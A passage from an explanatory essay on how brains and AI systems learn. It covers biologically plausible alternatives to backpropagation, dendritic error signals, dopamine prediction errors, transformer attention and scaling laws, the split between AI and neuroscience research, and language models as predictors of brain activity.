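In the chain, let the fixed number be 1. The second weight changes as before, from 2 to 1.95. The first weight's correction is now error × fixed number × input = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of 0.3. The output becomes 0.78 and the loss about 0.30. Backpropagation reduced the loss further, to 0.17, but it needed the value of the second weight to correct the first, and this rule does not.

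If the fixed number is −1, which has the wrong sign, the first weight rises and the loss triples to about 1.5 after five steps. But the middle unit's activity rises with the first weight, and the second weight's corrections are proportional to that activity, so the second weight falls faster and faster. By the twelfth step, the forward weights have adapted to the initially wrong feedback signal, and the loss is below 0.05.

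A full network uses a fixed grid of random numbers instead of the single number. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the direction of the resulting error signals with the direction of those from backpropagation. At first the angle between them was about 90 degrees, so the random signals gave no useful guidance. The angle shrank as the forward weights roughly aligned with the feedback, though it never reached zero. The method misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error rate was still only 2.4% when the researchers randomly removed half the connections in each direction.

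*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) tested variants of feedback alignment and of target propagation, which sends back desired activities instead of errors. Many did well on digits, but they did significantly worse than backpropagation on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Feedback alignment had shown that learning does not require exact copies of the forward weights, but it was still unclear whether a brain could learn to see without closer copies than feedback alignment uses.

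Researchers have since looked for ways the two paths might come to match by themselves. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes one in which random fluctuations in activity reveal where a pair of connections differ, so distant synapses can align without communicating directly. So far the mechanism works in artificial neurons.

### Predictive coding

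Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which each layer of the cortex predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lowest layer predicts sensory input. Prediction errors travel back up, and the layers adjust to minimize them. Researchers later applied the same scheme to networks that run from input to output, which made it a direct competitor to backpropagation.

Under this scheme, we hold the chain's input at 1 and fix its output at the target, 0, before changing any weight. The middle unit's activity can then change. The first weight predicts an activity of 0.5, but with a second weight of 2, the activity would have to be 0 to produce the right output. The unit settles at 0.1, where the sum of the two squared errors is smallest. The weights change only after this, each in proportion to the error at its own link. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight falls to 0.46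 because it predicted 0.5 and the unit is at 0.1, while the second weight hardly changes.

Each weight changes using only information available at the two ends of its connection. But while the middle unit settles, it has to receive the output's error multiplied by 2, the strength of the forward connection. The network therefore still needs weight transport, but for settling instead of learning. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) list this weight copying among the reasons why the classical version of predictive coding is hard to build from real neurons, in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*.

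Many researchers valued predictive coding because it can approximate backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that it is better when it does not approximate backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the neural activity changes as a result. In what they call prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern it should have after learning, and the weights then change to preserve that pattern.

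An example with a bear shows how backpropagation and prospective configuration differ. The bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but, because of an ear injury, hears nothing. If the two expectations share a middle neuron, backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight of the river to that neuron, and so also weakens the correct expectation of salmon. In prospective configuration, the middle neuron's activity drops before any weights change. That would make the salmon prediction too low, so an error appears there as well, and the network strengthens the connection from the middle neuron to the salmon prediction to compensate.

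In simulations by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, as they presumably do in animals. They also report that it reproduces patterns from experiments on people and rats that backpropagation does not. These results make a reasonable case that backpropagation may be the wrong standard for judging theories of the brain. It is less clear whether the advantage holds in large networks. Song and colleagues found that it grew with depth in networks of up to about 15 layers, but they measured the average error over all of training, which favors methods that learn quickly at the start. In benchmarks that *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) cites, predictive coding matches backpropagation on small and medium image tasks but falls well behind in deeper networks.

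Mohammadi and Ororbia explain in *Error Highways* (2026) that the learning signal fades with distance from the fixed ends of the network, so the layers in between barely change. They added direct connections from the output error to selected layers, which let them train networks of up to 128 layers, though only on digits and small pictures of clothes. The distinction that Song and colleagues draw may disappear in very wide networks. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) shows that in certain simplified networks, the gradients of predictive coding match those of backpropagation as the width becomes much greater than the depth.

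The settling also takes time. Millidge told Quanta Magazine that a brain facing a leaping tiger cannot run a hundred rounds of adjustment before reacting, although a rough answer may come sooner. As of August 2026, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware.

### Teaching signals in dendrites

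The shape of pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, might keep error signals separate from ordinary ones. Neurons receive signals through branches called dendrites. A pyramidal neuron has one set near its cell body, where most feedforward input arrives, and another at the top of a long trunk, where most feedback arrives. Konrad Kording in 2001, and Blake Richards and colleagues more recently, modelled neurons that compute with the lower set and receive errors through the upper one, so that they could process input and learn at the same time.

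To look for these errors in an animal, an experimenter has to know what each neuron contributes to the task, and nobody knows this for natural behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning the contributions themselves. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. If the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. Over two weeks the mice improved, mainly because the second group became less active.

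The researchers used a microscope to record flashes of fluorescence, which mark a neuron's activity, at two heights on the trunk of each cell. The lower site stood in for the cell body. The two sites nearly always lit up together, so the researchers measured whether each upper flash was larger or smaller than usual for a lower flash of that size. From these differences alone, a simple classifier could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time. Using only the two seconds before the outcome, it could tell which trials were about to succeed 57% of the time. Both results are above the 50% expected from guessing, but only modestly.

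The direction of the signals is better evidence. The upper flashes were relatively large in the first group of neurons and relatively small in the second while the pattern was turning towards the target, and the reverse while it was turning away. This held in all six mice. A broadcast signal would have moved both groups in the same direction. In terms of the two-weight chain, the experimenters had set the second weight, positive for one group and negative for the other, and each neuron's dendrites received a signal with the matching sign.

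In other mice, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory neurons that quieten the upper dendrites. The error-related signals vanished and the mice did not learn properly. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led it, told MIT that it was the first biological evidence for learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex.

These signals followed how fast the error was changing, whereas textbook backpropagation uses the error itself. They would also be consistent with a form of target propagation. Francioni and colleagues do not know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses rather than just helping with the task from moment to moment. Silencing the dendrites could have impaired learning in either case. Because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment could not show whether errors pass from one layer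 of neurons to the next, the step that Crick found implausible.

In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) studied the same type of dendrite during a more natural task. Mice learned to lick a left or right spout depending on a sound. The researchers then moved both spouts to the right, so that a mouse aiming for the right spout often hit the left one. After 54% of these misses, the mouse tried again in the correct direction.

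A small subset of the dendrites responded strongly when the mouse missed and then corrected itself, but not when it missed and gave up. An ordinary error signal should have appeared after both kinds of miss. The cell bodies, by contrast, responded most after correct licks. The dendritic signal peaked about 200 milliseconds after the tongue touched the spout for the second time, which is too late to have caused the correction, but the signal could have helped the mouse learn from it. Scheib and colleagues did not interfere with the signal, so they could not tell whether learning depends on it.

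Max and colleagues argue from a wider range of evidence that the cortex does something like backpropagation. Researchers have recorded responses to mismatches between expectation and reality in people, monkeys, mice and birds, and neurons in the upper layers of the cortex seem to specialise in them. Max and colleagues reason that if the cortex has error neurons and all its synapses can change, it should make full use of those errors. They built a model of cortical circuits in which separate error neurons pass their signals from area to area, and it learned without alternating between forward and backward phases. The model counters the objection that neurons could not do this, but it is not evidence that they do. *Adjoint propagation of error signal through modular recurrent neural networks*, from February 2026, finds no conclusive evidence that brains send errors back through the forward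 pathways. In June, *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* offered results on how synapses might learn from changes in activity over time as a "first step" in testing the idea.

Distinguishing the theories may not require observing every synapse. Yamins and colleagues trained 1,056 artificial networks with different learning rules and found that they could identify each network's rule from the activity of some of its units over time. They suggested that the same might be possible with recordings from monkeys.

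### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

For one part of the brain, a learning algorithm did explain recordings that had puzzled neuroscientists. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the algorithm to psychologists who found that animals learn when events differ from what they expect. Their experiments led to mathematical models of learning, which helped computer scientists develop temporal-difference learning, a method for programs to learn to predict future rewards. Meanwhile, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz had recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine over wide areas. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the neurons' activity resembled the algorithm's error signal.

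The algorithm gives each situation a value, which is the total reward it predicts from then on. At every moment it compares the old prediction with what has happened since:

prediction error = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old situation)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. For simplicity, suppose γ is 1. A light comes on at an unpredictable time, followed by a drop of juice worth 1. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the learning rate is 0.1, the light's value rises to 0.1. The next drop produces an error of 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19, and so on until the light has a value of 1 and predicts the juice fully.

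| Event | Calculation | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives unexpectedly | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 | Burst of activity |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 | Burst of activity |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | Little change |
| Expected juice does not arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Drop in activity |

Juice that an animal expects does not excite its dopamine neurons, so they are not simply responding to reward. Their response also depends on when the reward comes. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes how a late reward causes a drop in their activity when it was due and a burst when it arrives.

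Distributional reinforcement learning, a later idea from AI that improved the performance of artificial agents, also turned out to match the dopamine neurons. Standard temporal-difference learning predicts only the average reward, whereas the distributional version predicts the whole range of likely rewards. It can do this with many predictors that differ in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises, as in the equations of *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. A predictor that learns equally fast from both kinds of surprise settles around 5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles around 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles around 2.5. A reward of 5 would then be a bad surprise relative to the prediction of 7.5 and a good one relative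 to the prediction of 2.5.

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported differences of this kind among the dopamine neurons of mice. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later found a similar pattern in single neurons of the monkey cortex, including differences in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. Neuroscientists knew what to look for because engineers had already developed the algorithm for their own purposes.

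### A rival account of dopamine

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine conveys what *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* calls a "causal association signal", not a prediction error. In their theory, ANCCR, an animal that gets a reward looks back for what might have caused it.

Looking forwards and looking back can give different answers. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a reward follows each time, but ten more rewards come without a tone. Looking forwards, a reward is certain after a tone, but looking back, only half the rewards came after one. Animals given such free rewards usually respond less to the tone, which fits the backward-looking theory. Prediction-error models can also explain this, because free rewards make the waiting time more valuable, so the tone brings less of an improvement.

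Qian and colleagues tried to separate the theories by having a second cue announce the extra rewards. Under a simple backward-looking rule, announced and unannounced extra rewards should weaken the original cue's association with reward equally, because the original cue precedes neither. They found that unannounced rewards weakened the association more, and concluded that animals look forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replied in January 2026 that the animals may have treated the two cues as partly the same. Every reward would then still have had a similar cue before it, which would have protected the association. That is possible, but it adds an assumption to the theory to fit the result.

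Another experiment is harder for the standard theory to explain. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. If the gap is ten times as long, they need about a tenth as many rewards, so the total time to learn stays the same. This relationship held across a twentyfold range in the number of experiences. Standard temporal-difference models do not predict it. Researchers could add a learning rate that grows with the gap, but the backward-looking theory produces the rule without that addition.

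Dopamine may also affect behaviour directly, which complicates all these experiments. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026), licking in mice given free rewards followed their dopamine responses more closely than it followed the value that a prediction-error model assigned to the cue. A change in licking may therefore not mean that the mouse's predictions have changed. *Putting desire on a budget* describes an older version of this view, in which dopamine governs how strongly animals act on values they have already learned.

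*Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* calls the link between dopamine and temporal-difference learning one of the "great triumphs of computational neuroscience", but also says the standard account faces increasing challenges. Both judgments seem right. The temporal-difference formula predicted when dopamine neurons would fire more, fire less or not respond, and any replacement will have to reproduce those results. Researchers have not yet found comparable evidence for backpropagation in the cortex.

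Even if the standard account of dopamine is correct, it doesn't explain how the brain works out which synapses to change, which is the problem backpropagation solves. Harnett told MIT that learning from dopamine alone is inefficient because all the neurons get basically the same signal. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema has suggested that attention marks the neurons responsible for an action, so that only their synapses respond when dopamine arrives. He and his colleagues showed that this combination gives basically the same equation as backpropagation but learns two to three times more slowly. There is evidence for each mechanism separately, but not yet that the brain combines them in this way.

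Engineers kept using backpropagation because it worked, and did not have to wait to find out whether the brain uses it. That question matters more to neuroscientists. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) describes some who would follow Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning first. Neuroscientists still have to find the learning rule the cortex uses.

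## Language models: capability from scale, and two research communities that parted

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer still consists of units and weights, and backpropagation still sets the weights. But no recordings from neurons shaped its design the way Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats shaped convolution. The researchers wanted better translations and shorter training times.

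### Attention as a weighted average

The word "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. In the phrase "river bank flooded", the other words make clear that it means the side of a river. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers. An operation called attention recalculates each list by mixing in information from the other words.

First, the network turns each word's list into three new ones, called the query, the key and the value, using weights it learned in training. To update "bank", the program multiplies the query of "bank" by the key of each word, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose the query of "bank" is (2, 1), and the two numbers in each value stand for water and money:

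| Word | Key | Score | Share | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| flooded | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |

To turn the scores into shares, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total. The new list for "bank" is the average of the three values, weighted by these shares. This is (0.88, 0.12), so "bank" now has much more to do with water than with money. If the first word were "savings", with the same key but a value of (0, 1), the result would be (0.21, 0.79).

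In a real network, training determines what the numbers represent, so nobody labels them "water" or "money", and each word's list can contain thousands of numbers. A transformer also computes many such averages in parallel, passes each word's list through ordinary units, and repeats the process in each layer. An average doesn't depend on word order, so the program adds information about each word's position. In a model that writes text, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words, because the model is learning to predict the words that follow.

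The term "attention" suggests psychology, but the link is loose. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call attention-based networks "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network in 2014. In an email that Karpathy published ten years later, Bahdanau traced the idea to translation exercises at school, in which pupils look back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" while they were finishing the paper.

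### Translation on parallel chips

Most earlier translation networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time and each step needed the result of the one before. With a 50-word sentence, the fiftieth step could not start until the other 49 had finished, however many processors were available. A transformer can calculate the scores for all 2,500 pairs of words at once. The number of pairs quadruples when the sentence doubles in length, but graphics chips do huge numbers of multiplications simultaneously. Attention also connects distant words directly, so the error signal has fewer steps to travel between them.

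"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported a BLEU score of 28.4 for translation from English to German. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was more than two points above the previous best, set by a combination of several networks. Training the largest model took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. OpenAI then used the transformer for next-token prediction, and its GPT-3 model, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

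### A number for every failure

Next-token prediction gives engineers a measure of error that needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the average over all tokens is called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the average more.

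A team with no theory of language can compare two training recipes by their loss. Neuroscientists rarely have such an easy measure for ranking two theories of a brain circuit. Brain-Score was an attempt to provide one for vision, but higher scores did not reliably bring better explanations.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI's clever techniques mostly harness a "much simpler and less interpretable process": training a predictor on a very large body of data.

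Much of the progress has come from the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained networks on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The networks were small and the tests fairly easy, so the proportions could differ in the largest models. Still, a good deal of the improvement seems to come from choosing and cleaning text, which includes work that Raschka calls boring, such as deciding how much computer code to include.

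### The power law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training uses more computation:

loss = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the amount of computation, C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and the units, and α was about 0.05. If C doubles, the loss is multiplied by 2^−0.05, or 0.966. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.90 after one doubling, 2.80 after two, and 2.12 after ten, which is about a thousand times as much computation. The law assumes that the network and its data grow along with the computation.

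The shape of the network mattered little over a wide range, so engineers could predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones without knowing what the large model would learn. Later versions of the scaling law add a constant minimum loss, since nobody can predict every word of a text.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports four training runs, each with roughly ten times as much computation as the last. On research papers the models had not seen, the loss fell from 0.527 to 0.463, 0.407 and then 0.383 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The first two steps each cut the loss by 12%, close to the 11% expected from the 2020 exponent, but the third cut it by only 6%. A better training recipe can lower the loss at every scale, and Magic matched a leading Chinese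 open model with about a fiftieth of the computation.

The scaling law does not predict which abilities come with a lower loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

### OpenAI's record of its losses

Laboratories usually keep these measurements secret, but in November 2026 Pachocki published them for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.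 It is hard to see how anyone could have deduced from the 47% figure that the model would be good at mathematics.

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the power law, the fall should gradually slow if computation increases steadily.

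gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, the next-token stage, for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in a few months. This fits the timing, because OpenAI's president had described a model from around March as the product of two years' research. The measurements could also mislead. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and another, from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI itself acknowledges that the test sample is small.

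Pretraining loss also leaves out a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar loss curve for Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. He finds loss excellent for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the second stage.

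This may partly explain why broader indices of capability show no matching jump in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered another hypothesis in a note on 5 December. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and that loss does not measure this.

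Reinforcement learning, like pretraining, can work without insight because engineers have a number to improve, such as how often programs pass their tests or a proof checker accepts proofs. The method is less reliable where success is harder to score, as with honesty.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of temporal-difference learning, argued in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, only to be overtaken by simpler methods that could use more computation. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

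Sutton found the lesson bitter because building knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but holds back progress in the long run. He recommended search and learning, which both improve with more computation, and thought the contents of minds were too complex to describe simply. On this view, engineers will make more progress if they don't wait for neuroscientists to explain thought.

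The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work, since people had designed convolution, chosen the architectures and assembled the training data. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, added that built-in knowledge matters most where data are scarce.

The history of vision networks supports both sides, since convolution was indispensable for years before vision transformers caught up. Patel and Han's result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Sutton, because selecting better data depends partly on human judgement. Sutton does not regard language models as a clear example of his argument either. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said they depend heavily on human knowledge, in the form of text, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

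### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Neural networks struggled for decades because ordinary processors were poor at doing many multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores on 1,000 machines to train a network that learned, among other things, to detect cats in video frames. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of similar size on three machines with graphics chips developed mainly for games.

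The transformer fits this account well. Its main advantage over recurrent networks was that it could keep thousands of small processors busy at once. Brains are full of recurrent connections, and Zador and colleagues complain that large language models leave the potential of recurrence unused, partly because engineers have no efficient way to assign credit in recurrent networks. Neurons also save energy by staying inactive most of the time, but inactivity saves little on a chip that multiplies every number in a grid, including the zeros.

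Hooker's idea is hard to test, because nobody can rerun the past with different chips, and supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware. The transformer's success also wasn't simply luck, since its designers deliberately suited it to the hardware they had. Google had built its own chips for neural networks by then. But some later evidence supports Hooker. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train certain recurrent networks in parallel, and these have rivalled transformers of similar size. Several recent language models combine the two designs. At least some of the old disadvantage of recurrent networks therefore came from how they ran on the available machines.

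### How the two communities separated

Neural Information Processing Systems (now NeurIPS), the conference that published the transformer paper, began as a meeting for people studying either biological or artificial networks. Its founders proposed it in 1986 and first held it in Denver in 1987. One of the zip code papers appeared there in 1989 and AlexNet in 2012. By then machine learning dominated the programme, and computational neuroscientists had founded their own meetings, CNS in 1992 and Cosyne in 2004. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025.

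AI itself had an older split. *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), by Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, mapped which authors AI papers cite together. Researchers who worked on neural networks and those who wrote programs with explicit symbols and rules formed separate groups, and the symbolic group dominated from the 1960s until the early 1990s. So when neural networks returned, the sceptics were mostly other computer scientists. Results like AlexNet's convinced them, which a closer resemblance to the brain would not have done.

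In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) examined 855,691 papers from 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. Only 26,374, about 3%, had AI terms in the title or abstract. Fontaine grouped the papers by vocabulary and built a network for each group that linked concepts appearing in the same paper. Each concept had a score between 0 and 1 for how close it was to the dense centre of its network. The scores for AI concepts fell in almost every group. In research on brain networks and neurological disorders, the average fell from 0.57 in 1970 to 0.20 in 2020. Even in the group on the mathematics of neural networks, it fell from 1 in 1983 to 0.34.

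Some of that decline may only reflect the arrival of many specialised AI terms, each with few links. But citations show a similar pattern. Since the 1990s, AI papers have drawn citations from a narrower range of neuroscience than other papers have. Their reach dropped sharply between 2014 and 2016, when deep learning was spreading through other sciences. An earlier study by Fontaine and colleagues, in 2024, found that a specialised group of researchers did most of the AI work in neuroscience.

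Fontaine nevertheless rejects the idea that the fields are simply drifting apart, because AI publications have multiplied in research on neurological disorders. But a neurologist can use a network as a tool to analyse brain scans without any exchange of ideas about how brains or networks compute. The study also covers only journals, and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so it cannot show how much they read neuroscience.

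Money and jobs also helped separate the two research communities. The BRAIN Initiative, the US government's flagship programme for studying the brain, had its largest budget, $680 million, in 2023. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in American AI at $109 billion in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, because BRAIN is only part of public funding for neuroscience and much of the AI money goes on chips and products. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

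Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, interviewed 12 researchers while this was happening. One compared the popularity of neural networks to "discovering a hammer in your toolbox and then hitting everything with it". Some researchers, however, worked across both machine learning and neuroscience. A co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for a reported $400–600 million, had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and DeepMind researchers led the 2020 study of distributional learning in dopamine neurons.

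### The case for neuroscience

Many prominent researchers think this separation is a mistake. Zador and colleagues, 27 people from both fields including Bengio and LeCun, call neuroscience an "essential driver" of AI. Besides convolution and attention, they credit it with reinforcement learning and the basic design of the modern computer, since John von Neumann drew on what little was known about the brain in the 1940s. They say machine learning took decades to use Hubel and Wiesel's discovery partly because few people were trained in both fields. Governments fund neuroscience mainly to improve health, and few researchers study the brain to build better machines.

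Their historical case is strongest for convolution. Reinforcement learning drew at least as much on experiments on animal behaviour as on recordings from neurons, and attention drew only slightly on neuroscience. They also acknowledge that AI tends to use neuroscience findings that are decades old. This supports the view that neuroscience gave AI several of its starting points, but not that recent discoveries about the brain have driven recent progress.

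The proposed "embodied Turing test" would require an artificial animal to behave indistinguishably from a real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam. The argument for it is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on abstract thought, so a machine with an animal's skills would be most of the way to human intelligence. Language models, however, reached research mathematics without first acquiring the skills of any animal. That counts against the proposed order of progress, but it doesn't make those skills any easier to build into a machine.

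The argument about energy has held up better. Zador and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same energy would power one for about 5,700 years.

Fellous and colleagues renewed the case in 2026 after a workshop whose participants included Zador and LeCun. Their report describes the two fields as only "loosely inter-connected", which does not fit well with the claim that one has driven the other. They point out that a language model tends to lose some of what it had learned when engineers continue to train it, whereas people absorb new memories daily, partly during sleep, with little damage to old ones. They also hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one, but we would expect the same if intelligence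 merely happened to evolve in creatures with bodies.

### Language models as predictors of brain activity

Language models owe little to the brain, but they are good at predicting its activity. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models in *The neural architecture of language* (2021), using much the same method as for vision, but with recordings from people reading or hearing language. For sentences, the best transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variation. Models that were better at next-word prediction also tended to match the brain better (a correlation of 0.44), but performance on other language tasks showed no such link. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the brain's language areas may also be optimised for prediction.

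The match seemed to follow a scaling law. Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth (2023) found that it improved steadily with the logarithm of model size, by about 15% from 125 million to 30 billion weights.

Simple confounds explain much of the 2021 result. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets, concentrating on one in which people read short passages in a scanner. The scanner's signal changes slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. The original analysis had divided sentences at random between fitting and testing, so a test sentence could have neighbours from the same passage in the fitting set. A trivial model that encoded only how close together sentences were in time predicted the recordings better than the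 language models did.

When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring sentences together, the scores fell. Transformers with random weights explained nothing beyond each sentence's length and its position in the passage, although their earlier success had suggested that the architecture itself was brain-like. For models trained on text, length, position and a fixed list of numbers for each word accounted for most of the remaining match. Context and sentence structure, which transformers handle far better than their predecessors, contributed only a little.

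A similar problem affects evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine patients listening to a podcast. Language models could partly predict the activity associated with a word before the speaker said it. But words that occur together are related, so activity that reflects the current word also carries some information about the next. Inés Schönmann and colleagues showed in 2025 that the sound of the speech gives the same apparent sign of anticipation, although a recording cannot predict anything.

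Under stricter tests, some match between language models and people remains, but, as with vision networks, it no longer improves as the models become more capable. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas grew while they were learning grammar and other rules of language, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023) had already found that larger models are worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people take to read each word.

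The best evidence in the models' favour comes from an experiment that used one to control brain activity. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) recorded five people's responses to 1,000 sentences and fitted a model based on GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. They then searched a large body of text for new sentences that the model predicted would produce especially strong or weak responses in the language areas, and the predictions held when they tested the sentences on other people. The researchers could also describe much of the pattern without the network. The language areas respond more strongly to surprising sentences, and the response also depends on how well formed the sentence is.

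## Wiring diagrams and brain simulations: the attempt to start from the brain

Another way to learn how brains compute is to copy one. Researchers make a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them, and then run it as a computer program. Neuroscientists have finished connectomes of a worm and a fruit fly and mapped a small piece of a mouse's brain. They know one tiny circuit, in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, even better.

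### Thirty neurons in a crab's stomach

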